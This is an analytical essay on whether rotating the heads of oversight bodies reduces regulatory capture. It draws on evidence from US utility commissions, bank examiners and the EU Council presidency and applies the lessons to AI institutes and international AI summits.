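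Overlapping engagements could provide the fresh look without a complete change. Two evaluators with equal access would work at a developer together, and every few years one would be replaced while the other stayed. The EU's exception for joint audits rests on a similar idea. The newcomer could examine evidence withheld from the public and ask the remaining evaluator how it and the predecessor had interpreted it. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Repeatable tests would let the newcomer check the predecessor's results.

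## Do regulators with shorter terms resist industry better?

The most detailed study of this question found that in the United States in the 1980s, state regulators with shorter terms challenged electricity companies less often, and households in their states paid more for power. Italian audit firms, by contrast, seem to have become stricter once their clients could no longer reappoint them. Research on banks shows that the choice of supervisor can affect a bank's rating and even its survival, but nobody seems to have measured whether requiring bank examiners to rotate improves their work.

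### Why a regulator might avoid a fight

In the 1980s, a commission in each American state decided how much local electricity companies could charge. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) argues that commissioners who want to serve the public may still go easy on a company because they fear criticism. The phrase "minimal squawk" comes from the economist George Hilton, who suggested in 1972 that regulators pacify companies in the hope of getting a job in the industry. By the time Leaver wrote, laws had largely prevented such moves. Leaver's regulators worry instead about what professional peers or employers outside the industry think of them, and a company can exploit that worry without offering a bribe or a job.

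Leaver's 2007 working paper, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, gives the full model. A company's costs are either high or low, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The regulator gets an imperfect hint about the costs, then either opens a review to cut prices (the "tough" decision, which is right when costs are low) or does nothing (the "generous" decision, which is right when costs are high). More able regulators get more accurate hints. Regulators know their own ability, but their future employers have to guess it from what they can see.

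The company threatens to publicise any tough decision that turns out to be wrong, but it keeps quiet about mistaken lenient decisions because it profits from them. No one else knows about those mistakes, so a regulator who wrongly does nothing is safe from exposure.

Suppose that half of all regulators are able and get the right hint about costs 90% of the time, while the rest get it 60% of the time. If they all follow their hints, an employer who sees a generous decision learns nothing and still thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator is able. A tough decision raises that estimate to 60% if it proves right and lowers it to 20% if it proves wrong. A less able regulator whose hint points to low costs will be right 60% of the time, so being tough leads to an average estimate of 44%, which is worse than the 50% from being generous. For an able regulator the average is 56%, so only the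 less able gain by ignoring the hint and being generous.

The length of the term matters because Leaver assumes that regulators enjoy having made a good decision only while they remain in office, but live with their reputation for ever afterwards. With a term of T years and an annual discount rate of i, the weight on reputation is

1 / ((1+i)^(T+1) − 1)

At a discount rate of 5%, this weight is 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.5 for a six-year term. If a right decision is worth 1, the less able regulators in the example avoid tough decisions once the weight exceeds 3.3, which happens with four-year terms but not with five-year terms.

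Even then, they ignore only some of the hints that call for toughness, about 1% with four-year terms and about 9% with one-year terms. The share never goes above 13%, because employers would start to treat generosity as a sign of low ability. The effect could be larger with other numbers, but the model is better at predicting its direction than its size.

The theory of capture predicts that regulators with shorter terms resist industry better. Over a long term, a regulator and a company learn to trust each other, and each can threaten to expose the other's past favours, so a corrupt bargain becomes easier to keep. Similarly, in the simple model of annual favours, a chair who stays longer has more to lose by breaking the deal. Several governments have acted on this reasoning. Italy, for example, moved to limit the term of its central bank's governor after a scandal in 2005, but Leaver warned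 that a short term might make the fear of criticism worse.

The two theories differ only in what they predict when a company's costs fall. When costs rise, doing nothing is the right decision anyway, and neither theory predicts that term length will matter.

### More reviews and lower bills

The commissions let a company collect enough revenue to cover its operating costs and earn a fair return on its assets. A company with costs of $100 million, assets of $500 million and an allowed return of 8% could collect $140 million a year. If its costs then fell to $90 million, it would keep the extra $10 million a year until the commission recalculated its allowed revenue. The company had no reason to ask for a review, so the commission had to start one.

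Leaver followed 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Most of the states gave their commissioners four- or six-year terms. Five states changed the length of terms by law during that period, and their average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. Pennsylvania made the largest cut, from ten years to five.

The results contradict the capture theory. Leaver estimates that lengthening terms from five to six years raised the chance that a company would face a review in a given year by an average of 6 percentage points. The increase was 12 points where costs had fallen most, and there was no effect where costs had risen most.

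Reviews became rarer everywhere during the 1980s, especially in the states that changed their terms. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990 in those states, and from 57% to about 25% in states that kept terms of six years or more. A difference of this size between two small groups of states could be due to chance, but the more detailed estimates are in the same direction.

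The records did not consistently show whether the commission or the company had asked for a review. But each extra year in the commissioners' term was associated with a price about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour, whereas customers should have paid more if longer terms had simply encouraged companies to ask for higher prices.

Leaver calculates that this saved the average household about $20 a year, which is probably an overestimate. The calculation assumes that a household used 105 million BTU of electricity, or about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly three times what a typical American home uses. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be about $7. The direction of the result doesn't depend on this figure, but the benefit to each household was small.

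It is less certain that fear of criticism explains the pattern. Commissioners with longer terms may have known their jobs better, and Leaver had no data on individual commissioners that could separate experience from time left in office. Two findings give some reason to doubt the experience explanation. In 11 states that shortened their terms between 1976 and 1988, the share of companies under review dropped by about 20 percentage points around the time of the change. A shorter term immediately brings the search for another job closer, but it doesn't immediately reduce commissioners' experience. Controlling for a rough measure of experience also strengthened the effect of longer terms when costs were falling.

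When Leaver compared each company only with itself over time, the contrast between falling and rising costs was also no longer clear, partly because so few states had changed their rules. And lower bills aren't always in the public interest, since a commission that sets rates too low may discourage a company from maintaining its network.

Leaver measured the term set by law, not how long commissioners served. A state with six-year terms could have had commissioners who left after two years, and one with four-year terms could have reappointed the same person several times. The study is therefore evidence against short terms more than against a limit on total service. It also can't show what would happen with terms of 15 or 20 years. Leaver thinks regulators may respond to both inducements and criticism, in which case longer terms could help up to a point and then do harm. Leaver explicitly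 stops short of recommending jobs for life.

This makes the American result easier to reconcile with the Italian one. The Italian audit firms became stricter in their last term, which was as long as their earlier ones. By then they had spent six years learning about the client, and they still had other clients when the term ended. A commissioner on a short term has had less time to learn and soon needs a new job. A single long term can remove the hope of reappointment without limiting a commissioner to a short time in office.

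### Who can complain about an AI oversight body?

An AI institute faces a similar imbalance. If it warns that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can publish its own tests, complain to ministers and accuse the institute of holding back innovation. If the institute wrongly clears a model, the developer has no reason to say so. A director on a short appointment who hopes to work in the field afterwards has good reason to keep in mind that a mistaken warning will be more embarrassing than a mistaken clearance.

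A ban on jobs at AI companies wouldn't remove this pressure, because the employer who notices the mistake could be a university or another government department. Leaver suggests that mid-career academics in short-term posts may be especially exposed to it, since they care about their peers' respect and will need another job. Older civil servants have less to lose. This is a problem for AI oversight bodies, which often want to hire mid-career researchers.

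The imbalance is probably weaker for AI than for electricity prices. A dangerous model that an institute has cleared may cause visible harm, and independent researchers test many models after release. In Leaver's model, the bias disappears when both kinds of mistake become public, because less able regulators then have no decision that would keep their mistakes hidden. Leaver therefore recommends supporting groups with opposing interests, such as consumer forums, and independent audits that publicise good decisions as well as bad ones. An AI institute could similarly have another evaluator re-examine some of the models it cleared, as well as any that a developer complained about.

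### State and federal bank examiners

Bank supervision gives cleaner evidence of how much the choice of supervisor matters. Under the Riegle Act of 1994, many state-licensed American banks have alternated between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year, not to mix strict and lenient supervisors. Because the calendar determines whose turn it is, a difference between state and federal ratings is unlikely to come from one group seeing banks in worse condition.

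Examiners end each examination by rating the bank from 1 (best) to 5. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed some of the federal downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital to absorb losses under federal supervision.

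Leniency seems to have had serious consequences. States whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones had higher rates of bank failure, and a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble if its state examiners had been especially lenient towards it. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether alternation might still be efficient, with a quick state check followed by a thorough federal one. They rejected the idea because state examiners reversed federal downgrades and were most lenient when the local economy was weak and banks needed the closest attention.

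Concern for that local economy appears to have been the main reason for the leniency. Unemployment explained more of the difference between states than any other factor, and shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed. The study found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job at a bank, as an explanation. An earlier version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) gave capture more weight. Banks pay fees to state examiners but not to federal ones, and the gap in leniency was wider for larger banks, which pay more. The later version is the better guide because it has more evidence on causes.

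Replacing a state examiner would leave these causes in place, because the new examiner would still work for an agency that worried about local jobs and lacked staff.

This alternation also differs from giving one agency a new chair, because it changes the employer, the budget and the political pressures along with the person. The results show that the supervisor matters, which is necessary for rotation to work, but not that rotation cures capture.

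The evidence from bank supervision counts against rotation in one respect. Before the Riegle Act, state and federal examiners both oversaw state-chartered banks in every period. When they began alternating instead, supervision became significantly more lenient, because the stricter federal examiners were absent half the time. Banks also knew when those examiners would return, and improved some balance-sheet figures as a federal examination approached. The FDIC nevertheless counts alternation among its defences against capture, according to *Bank Supervision* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDIC reasons that more examiners see each bank over time. That is true, but they see it one after another, and a lenient examiner can undo a strict one's work. Assigning two evaluators to an AI developer at the same time would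 avoid both problems, provided that neither could overrule the other.

### A strict examiner at the right moment

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the same alternating schedule to study what strictness achieved during the financial crisis. Banks whose last examination before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 had been by the state were due for a federal one next. The paper uses this accident of timing to estimate the effect of having at least one federal examination in the 18 months after the collapse. Banks due for a state examination were similar to those due for a federal one in size, profits and earlier ratings.

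| Outcome, from late 2008 to 2013 | Effect of stricter supervision | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 0.22 worse | 2.05 |
| Chance of public enforcement action | +5.7 percentage points | 18% |
| Chance of failure | +3.2 percentage points | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's collapse to the bank's failure | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Insurance fund's loss, as a share of a failed bank's assets | −9.2 percentage points | 22% |

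The failure rate was higher because strict examiners made banks admit losses they had not reported, and regulators then closed banks that more lenient supervision would have left open, not because strict examiners ruined healthy banks. Banks under stricter supervision also paid out less to shareholders, which left more money to cover losses. The estimates in the last two rows are less certain because they rely on only 116 failures, and the one for the insurance fund's loss is only weakly significant.

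Banks under stricter supervision also lent less, in every category of loan, and cut staff and branches during a recession. Correia and colleagues conclude that some temporary leniency can be worthwhile in a crisis. Stricter oversight isn't always better, and a strict AI institute could delay useful models as well as dangerous ones.

The effect of that first examination lasted for years. During the crisis, supervisors were short of staff and concentrated on banks already identified as troubled. A bank that a federal examiner had marked down early therefore kept getting more attention, and the gap in ratings between the two groups closed only in 2014. Later examiners worked from the concerns their predecessors had recorded, so a bank that nobody had flagged could escape scrutiny for some time.

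An AI oversight body with few testers has to set priorities in the same way. If its head decides early on that a danger or developer needs little attention, a successor may inherit that choice along with the list of planned tests. Rotation would bring a fresh look only if the successor had enough time and staff to examine what the predecessor had left out.

### Tough and lenient individuals

Examiners within one agency also differ. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of companies that own banks, from 2005 to 2023. They predicted each rating from the previous rating and from financial and market data, which explained 70% to 80% of the variation. They then measured how far the actual ratings differed from the predictions.

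Some examiners were consistently tougher than others. An examiner whose ratings of other companies averaged one grade harsher than predicted tended to rate the next company about a quarter of a grade harsher. Tough examiners did not seem to oversee companies with worse starting ratings, so the difference probably comes from the examiners.

This gives a reason for rotation unrelated to capture. Suppose that one examiner in five is lenient and the rest are strict. If a bank has the same examiner for 15 years, there is a 20% chance that it never has a strict one. If a new examiner, chosen at random, arrives every five years, that chance falls to 0.8%. But the chance that the bank has a lenient examiner at some point rises from 20% to 49%.

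Rotation reduces the number of companies that avoid scrutiny for long periods, but not the average leniency. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the harm develops. Bad loans build up slowly, so a strict examiner who succeeds a lenient one may find them in time. An AI developer might release its most dangerous model while the lenient examiner is in charge, and a strict one five years later would be too late.

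Beyhaghi and colleagues also found signs that close contact helps examiners learn things that aren't in public data. Ratings were closer to the predictions when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the company, or when the examination was remote. The differences were small, at about 15% and 12% of the average gap between actual and predicted ratings. They were larger for companies without publicly traded shares, about which outsiders know less. Examiners who visit in person can question managers and look through detailed records, so they have more reason to depart from what the public figures suggest.

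Closeness could also make examiners too friendly, though. The study measured how far ratings departed from the predictions in either direction, so a local examiner who knew more could look the same as one who had become too friendly. Beyhaghi and colleagues think the local examiners knew more, because unusual ratings predicted what companies did next. After a rating one grade harsher than expected, a company's assets shrank by 5.9%. But a bad rating brings restrictions, so a company might shrink even if the examiner was wrong. Unexpectedly lenient ratings preceded more bad loans, which is better evidence that those ratings were wrong, although the leniency may itself have encouraged the risky lending.

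These results also concern an examiner's distance from the bank, not time in post. An examiner could rotate to another local bank every five years and still visit in person, so the results don't show that rotation destroys information. They do suggest that replacing a well-informed examiner with a distant one would be a poor exchange.

The average examiner's strictness also changed over time. Ratings were most lenient relative to the predictions during the financial crisis and strictest in 2014, after Congress had tightened the law, and they became lenient again before several banks failed in 2023. When a whole agency becomes more lenient, an examiner rotated in from another office is unlikely to be much stricter than the one they replace.

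### The missing rule at the FDIC

Signature Bank, which the FDIC supervised, and Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, both failed in March 2023. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) examined why supervisors had been slow to act on problems they already knew about, using documents from 60 institutions and interviews with 109 federal examiners. It concluded, among other things, that the FDIC should consider requiring more of its staff to rotate.

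The FDIC already limited the examiners who lead its inspections to five years at a large bank, or two consecutive examinations at a small one. But its case managers could stay with the same bank indefinitely. They are the main point of contact for a large bank, review the examiners' reports and plan how the bank should correct its problems. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, make people in similar roles rotate every five years.

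Some examiners told GAO that case managers for two of the selected banks had shown biased behaviour, including holding informal meetings with the bank that may have been inappropriate. Examiners also said that managers sometimes changed or deleted important findings without asking them. One lead examiner learned that findings were missing only when the final report was going to the bank.

These accounts show how someone above the examiners could weaken supervision even when the examiners rotate, but they don't show that long service was the cause. GAO chose a small number of banks, and its results can't be generalised to the whole agency. Managers may also have had good reasons for some of the changes, since they can compare a report with those on other banks. In one case a manager made a report harsher by adding a violation without explaining the evidence for it.

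The FDIC rejected the recommendation, telling GAO that case managers are a separate safeguard against capture and inconsistency. This makes some sense, because a case manager who stays while the lead examiners change can notice when one of them is unusually lenient. But the safeguard depends on the case manager being independent, which the examiners had questioned. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (June 2026) still listed the rotation of case managers among the changes that the FDIC had not made.

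GAO bases its case on interviews and on the general principle that no single employee should have too much influence. It doesn't measure what rotation achieves, and there seems to be no published study of whether the five-year rules at the Federal Reserve and the OCC have made supervision stricter or banks safer. Comparing the three agencies wouldn't show whether rotation works, since they supervise different banks and differ in many other ways. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisor had a rotation rule, but one failure can't show that the rule was useless.

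Rotation is also hard to separate from the other safeguards agencies use. The FDIC bars the lead examiner of a large bank from working there for a year after leaving the agency, and it is supposed to review the files of any lead examiner who joins a bank they examined in the previous 18 months. GAO found in 2020 that the FDIC did not systematically ask departing examiners where they were going, so it could miss people whose files it should have reviewed, a problem that a rotation rule does little to fix.

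The FDIC did accept another of GAO's 2024 recommendations, which was to make managers consult the examination team and other specialists before changing important findings at large banks, and to record any disagreement. According to GAO, the FDIC had put such procedures in place by June 2026. The Federal Reserve and the OCC already held meetings for this purpose. An AI institute could adopt the same practice whether or not it limits its director's term. Its testers would then know when the director had softened a finding, and a successor could read their objections.

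## What has the EU's six-month presidency shown?

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt EU laws, has changed its chair every six months since 1958, far more often than auditors or bank examiners rotate. Its experience suggests that even a six-month term gives the chair real power over what a body discusses, and probably some over what it decides. Rotation shares that power among governments, but it hasn't kept companies from forming ties with the presidency. Member states have also spent decades adding arrangements to restore the continuity they lose through rotation.

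### What the chair controls

A country, rather than a person, holds the presidency. According to Häge's *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2019), the six governments of the European Coal and Steel Community gave each member a three-month turn in 1952, whatever its size, and the Treaty of Rome later extended this to six months. With 27 members, a country's turn now comes every 13 and a half years. During its six months, its ministers and officials chair most of the Council's meetings, including the working parties in which national officials go through draft laws in detail.

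The treaties barely define the chair's powers, many of which grew out of habit. The chair decides which groups meet, when and for how long. It suggests compromises and keeps the single text on which everyone negotiates. In private talks known as "confessionals", each government tells the chair what it would really accept.

The chair also negotiates with the European Parliament on behalf of the other governments, in closed meetings called trilogues. *Entrepreneurs of Compromise* (Vaznonytė, 2022) reports that trilogues were used for less than 10% of EU legislation in 2005 but about 75% in 2016. A chair could exaggerate Parliament's demands to persuade the other governments to accept a deal that suited its own country. But the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, also attends and could expose the exaggeration.

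Häge distinguishes scheduling power, which is control over which subjects get the Council's time, from proposal-making power, which lets the chair move the content of a decision towards its own preference, mainly by drafting the compromises. The Council's handbook for presidencies accepts that a government will let its political priorities influence the order of business, but tells it to stay neutral on content. Other governments have good reason to tolerate a biased timetable and resist a biased compromise, because the timetable delays their business by six months at most, while the compromise can cost them money for years.

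### Choosing what to discuss

In *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, Häge (2016) used the Council's calendars to study how much its timetable changes with the chair. Häge calculated the share of working-party time spent on each of 17 policy areas in each month from 1995 to 2014. After removing long-term trends, Häge measured how much of the remaining variation followed the 40 presidencies in that period and how much was seasonal or random.

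The presidency accounted for 37% of the variation in the share of meeting time spent on research, 29% for telecommunications and 28% for fisheries, but only 10% for transport and none for environment. The typical presidency moved research's share about 31% above or below its average.

Häge calls this a "hoop test", meaning that failing it would have ruled out scheduling power but passing it is only weak evidence. A crisis that happened to last for one presidency would produce the same pattern as a chair's priorities. The test also doesn't show what each government wanted. Vaznonytė (2020), in *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, supplies some of this information by hand-coding the programmes that presidencies published between 1997 and 2017. An issue's importance to the government in office best explained its prominence in the programme. Programmes only state what a presidency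 intends to do, and they vary so much in length and style that Häge had decided against using them. Still, the calendars and the programmes have different weaknesses and suggest the same conclusion.

However, the business a presidency inherits limits what its chair can do. Vaznonytė estimates that recent presidencies' agendas differ by about 30% in the weight they give each issue, and that the rest comes from earlier chairs.

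The zero result for environment may be the most useful one for an AI institute. One working party handled all of the EU's internal environmental policy and by convention met every week, so the chair had little left to schedule. Similarly, if an institute tested every major model against a fixed list of dangers, its director would have less room to neglect any of those dangers, however long they served.

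In two cases, the government holding the presidency used its control of the timetable to delay a law it opposed. Britain stalled a law limiting working hours during its 1992 presidency, but the Council adopted it the next year. In early 1999 Germany inherited an informal agreement on a law about scrapping old cars, which mattered greatly to its car industry. It postponed the formal vote until the end of its term and used the time to gather enough allies to block the law. Häge describes such cases as unusual for the amount of lobbying and public attention they attracted.

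In the German case, rotation gave the chair to a government with a strong reason for delay just as the law was about to pass. But rotation also ended that government's turn six months later, and the law was adopted in 2000.

### Shaping what is decided

Showing that a chair changes the content of laws is harder, because a government may get what it wants simply because others want the same thing. In *The Council Presidency*, Warntjen (2008) tried to separate the chair's influence from such luck, using data on 94 disputed issues in proposals that were pending in 1999 and 2000, when the EU had 15 members. Each of the 1,381 observations was one state's position on one issue.

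For every issue, Warntjen predicted what the Council would have decided if the chair had no special influence, then checked whether the real outcome was closer to a given state's wishes than the prediction was. Because researchers disagree about how the Council bargains, Warntjen used two models. The compromise model averages all the states' positions, weighted by their voting power and by how much each cares about the issue. The pivot model assumes hard bargaining, in which the least enthusiastic state whose vote is still needed gets exactly what it wants.

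Suppose seven states with equal votes want to raise a limit from zero, the first to 10, the second to 20 and so on up to 70. Five of them must agree. The five most ambitious states all want at least 30, so the pivot model predicts 30. If all seven care equally, the compromise model predicts 40. If the state that wants 70 is in the chair, an outcome of 45 is better for it than either model predicted. An outcome of 35 is better for it than the pivot model predicted, but worse than the compromise model predicted.

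States did better than predicted when they held the presidency at the final stage, which Warntjen dated by the signing of the law. Holding it earlier, when the Commission made the proposal or when ministers first reached agreement, brought no reliable advantage. The table shows a state's estimated chance of beating each prediction, with and without the Commission on its side.

| Prediction and Commission support | Not in the chair | In the chair at the end |
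|---|---|---|
| Compromise model, no support | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise model, support | 49.9% | 66.3% |
| Pivot model, no support | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Pivot model, support | 32.4% | 55.7% |

In the compromise model, holding the chair roughly doubles a state's odds of a good result (the coefficient is 0.696, and e^0.696 is about 2). This less than doubles the chance of a good result, as the first row shows. The estimate uses the 1,075 observations for which Parliament's position was known. Across all 1,381 observations, without controlling for what the Commission and Parliament wanted, the chair raises the odds by about 57% (a coefficient of 0.453), and the effect is only weakly significant. Since only one state can hold the chair when a law is signed, at most 94 observations are of a state in that position.

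If the chair's advantage came from the right to draft compromises, it should also have appeared when ministers first reached agreement. Warntjen suspects that the chair gains from private information and the rush to finish, but also raises the possibility that governments influence the timing of decisions rather than their content. In that case, a chair could appear successful by speeding up laws it already likes and leaving the others to its successor, without changing the text of any of them.

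Thomson (2008), in *The council presidency in the European Union*, also found that outcomes favoured the state holding the presidency at adoption. This is only partly independent confirmation of Warntjen's finding, because both studies used data from the same project and have the same problem with timing. But their methods differ. Thomson compared distances on scales from 0 to 100. Warntjen objects that 100 points could mean €2.5 billion for an education programme on one issue and a change of wording on another, and uses a yes-or-no measure that avoids this comparison.

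Budgets offer a better test, since a government can't easily leave them to its successor. Häge's review cites research in which states received a larger share of EU money when they chaired the budget talks, and directed more development aid to their former colonies during their presidencies. But most case studies find that the chair has little influence on content. During a German presidency in the 1990s, for example, other governments fiercely resisted Germany's late change to the text of a pollution law, although parts of the change survived.

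The political scientist Mareike Kleine argues that governments trust a chair's compromises only when the chair has nothing to gain from them, so a chair with a stake in a law tends to keep it off the agenda. Her explanation fits both the case studies and the doubts about timing. Similarly, the head of an AI institute who was known to favour one developer might put off a test until next year rather than soften its result. Softening the result would invite a challenge from the staff who ran the test, but a delay might go unnoticed.

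### Fifty years of repairs

Complaints about lost continuity are nearly as old as the presidency. In 1979, three senior politicians reviewing the EU's institutions wanted to avoid "the virtual breakdown in Council work under some particularly 'bad' Presidencies". The table lists the main proposals and reforms that Häge describes.

| Year | Proposal or reform |
|---|---|
| 1975 | The Tindemans report proposes 12-month terms, but governments keep six |
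| 1979 | The three politicians ask for more staff support and firmer authority for the chair |
| 1981 | The "troika" lets the chair draw on the previous and next presidencies in foreign affairs |
| 2002 | Governments agree to plan several years ahead, and the next presidency may start chairing some groups early |
| 2006 | Three successive presidencies begin to share an 18-month programme |
| 2009 | The Lisbon Treaty gives national leaders' summits and foreign affairs longer-serving chairs |

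Under the reforms of 1981 and 2002, the successor takes on some of the work before the handover, much like the shadowing that audit firms use. The reforms were possible because everybody knew who would come next.

The shared programmes have been less impressive. Each government adds its own priorities, so the programmes are broad, and Vaznonytė notes that they tend to be out of date before the 18 months end. The ministries that coordinate a presidency take more interest in them than the ministries that handle particular subjects, and the programmes can't do much for continuity if the people who chair the meetings pay little attention to them.

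The Council also has a permanent secretariat, which helps each presidency with scheduling and running meetings. Its officials keep their posts when the chair changes, and they chair some administrative working groups. A small state can therefore run the Council without building a large organisation for its six-month term, though this also gives the permanent staff more influence.

The Lisbon Treaty ended six-month rotation where governments thought it did the most harm. The European Council, in which national leaders set the EU's general direction, now elects a president for two and a half years, renewable once. Its first three presidents all won a second term. In foreign policy, the EU's High Representative, who normally serves for five years, now chairs the ministers' meetings, and the High Representative's staff chair most of the working parties.

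The change in foreign policy made it possible to test the effects of longer terms. Häge (2020), in *Allocating political attention in the EU's foreign and security policy*, compared 18 half-years before the treaty with 10 after it, using working parties on trade and development, which kept their rotating chairs, as a comparison group. If longer terms brought continuity, the number of meetings each foreign policy group held should have varied less from one half-year to the next. If a neutral, expert chair made negotiations more efficient, the groups should have met less often. The study found no measurable change in either direction.

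This result is surprising because the reform made the chair's term about ten times as long. Rotation may have done less damage to foreign policy than its critics believed. In Häge's earlier study, the typical presidency moved foreign affairs' share of meeting time by only about 3% of its average, so there was little instability at that level to remove. The new chairs may also have used their powers poorly, and Häge thinks a lack of capability and ambition could explain the result. Counting meetings also can't show whether policy became more consistent or better. The study is a good reason not to assume that a longer term alone will produce continuity, but it isn't evidence that six months is long enough to learn a difficult job.

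### The sponsors stay

Holding the presidency is expensive, and the EU budget doesn't cover all of it. Many governments have asked companies to help pay for events, and in return a company may display its logo beside the presidency's. Microsoft sponsored Slovakia in 2016, Malta and Estonia in 2017 and Austria in 2018, according to Euronews' *Coca-Cola, BMW and Microsoft* (2019). Those were four of the five presidencies between July 2016 and December 2018. When one government's turn ended, Microsoft could offer its support to the next. This is close to what De Chiara and Schwarz's model of later jobs predicts, because a company with a reputation for generosity doesn't need to know any one chair for long.

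In 2019 the campaign group foodwatch complained about Coca-Cola's sponsorship of the Romanian presidency. The Council replied that sponsorship was a matter for the government concerned. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, rejected that answer in January 2020 because the presidency is part of the Council and the public can't be expected to distinguish its official meetings from its other events. The Ombudsman said the Council's refusal to take responsibility was maladministration and told the Council to issue guidance.

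The Council accepted the recommendation and circulated a near-final draft of the guidance to governments in June 2021 (Council of the European Union, 2021). The Irish Presidency's *Sponsorship Guidelines for Ireland's EU Presidency 2026* restates the guidance that sponsorship must not affect the Council's decisions or appear to. However, the guidance only encourages governments to publish their lists of sponsors. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman encourages Council to assess risks around use of sponsorship* (2024) found that the public still often couldn't tell who the sponsors were, what they gave or what they received in return.

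The Cypriot and Irish presidencies of 2026 made different choices about sponsorship. In January, foodwatch protested that Cyprus had listed Coca-Cola as a "Gold sponsor" and asked the presidency to cancel the agreement (*Voluntary measures have failed*, 2026). Ireland, which followed Cyprus in July, decided not to seek commercial sponsorship for the central running of its presidency, according to the Irish Presidency's *Transparency* page. Sponsors could still support other events, but the government promised to publish the agreements.

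None of this proves capture. Sponsors can't pay for the Council's formal proceedings. The Ombudsman found a risk that the public would suspect influence but did not find that a sponsor had changed a decision, so the finding falls well short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss require.

The case shows how rotation can weaken responsibility for a conflict of interest. Each government deals with sponsors during six months full of events, then leaves the problem to others for more than a decade. The Council, the only party present throughout, at first denied that the matter was its business. An AI oversight body with a rotating chair would need rules on gifts and outside funding that bind the body itself, because rules that each chair adopts will lapse or change with the chair.

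### The AI Act deal of 2026

The presidency has also handled AI policy directly. In November 2025, when Denmark held the presidency, the Commission proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act. One would delay the rules, due to apply from August 2026, for high-risk AI systems such as those used to screen job applicants. Cyprus took over in January and led the negotiations with Parliament. Talks failed in April, but the two sides reached a provisional deal in May, several weeks before Cyprus handed over to Ireland.

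At first glance, this seems to support short terms. A small country took over a complicated proposal partway through, recovered from a failed meeting and finished on time. It also had much other work to do. The Cyprus Presidency (2026) counted more than 860 meetings of ambassadors and working groups and 21 political trilogues, across all subjects, in the first three months of 2026.

But the August date put everyone under pressure, whoever was in the chair, because the rules would take effect then unless the amendments to delay them came in time. The Commission had written the proposal, and the permanent secretariat was there to help. One negotiation can't show whether a chair with a five-year term would have reached the same deal in the same month or avoided the failure in April.

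The deal's speed also doesn't show whose interests it served. To apply Warntjen's test, researchers would need to know what Cyprus and the other governments wanted on each disputed point, and what compromise they would have reached without the chair's influence. Many companies wanted more time to comply, so a quick agreement to delay could reflect either efficient chairing or successful lobbying. Researchers still disagree about the chair's influence, even though the Council has handled hundreds of laws under dozens of chairs.

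### From ministers to AI institutes

Governments in the Council know that the chair has national interests, whereas the chair of an AI oversight body is supposed to be neutral. When Germany chairs, for example, the other governments know that it has carmakers and can discount its proposals. Many presidencies also send two officials to a meeting, one to chair it and another to speak for the country. The other governments have their own experts, can outvote the chair and will eventually have a turn themselves. If the chair of an AI oversight body favours a developer, the staff and the public may not know, and there is no group of equals ready to object.

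The presidency is weak evidence that rotation would make an institute's chair more impartial, because its purpose is to share an advantage fairly among members whose interests are known. The arrangement works tolerably because every member gets a turn, but AI developers shouldn't get turns at running the body that tests them.

The comparison fits meetings between governments much better. Each of the main international AI summits since 2023 has had a different lead host, though no treaty sets the order.

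| Date | Host | Name | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Severe risks from the most advanced models |
| May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| February 2025 | France, with India | AI Action Summit | Investment, work and AI in the public interest |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Development and wider access to AI |

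Severe risk was the reason for the first summit, but within 15 months it had become one subject among many at the third. Summit hosts seem to have more scheduling power than the Council presidency, because they inherit hardly any unfinished laws. They can also easily neglect promises made to the previous host. In Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit, but the French hosts built their programme mainly around other themes.

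The hosts don't deserve all the credit or blame. By early 2025, governments had become more interested in economic growth and less interested in regulation, and the United States had a new president. Hosts also volunteer, so a country that wants to change the subject is more likely to offer to host. Both problems are smaller in the Council, where the order of presidencies is settled years ahead.

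The first summit commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and this part of the process has kept its subject. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired the report throughout, and full editions came out before both the Paris and Delhi summits. As in the EU, governments took turns leading the political work but kept the technical work under more stable leadership.

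The international network of AI institutes has had less continuous leadership. The United States was its first chair when members met in San Francisco in November 2024, but Elizabeth Kelly's departure left the post empty for about five months. By the end of 2025, Britain was the network's coordinator, and the members had dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suggests a narrower, more technical purpose, but the American institute had already dropped the word from its own name, so the change is weak evidence of what the British coordinator wanted.

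Under a rota like the Council's, the members would have known in advance who would replace the Americans, and the next coordinator could already have been helping. But a rota would also sometimes let a government with a leading AI developer at home coordinate the network. Like Germany with its carmakers in 1999, that government could leave an awkward joint test off the calendar until its turn was over.

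## Which routes to capture stay open when the chair changes?

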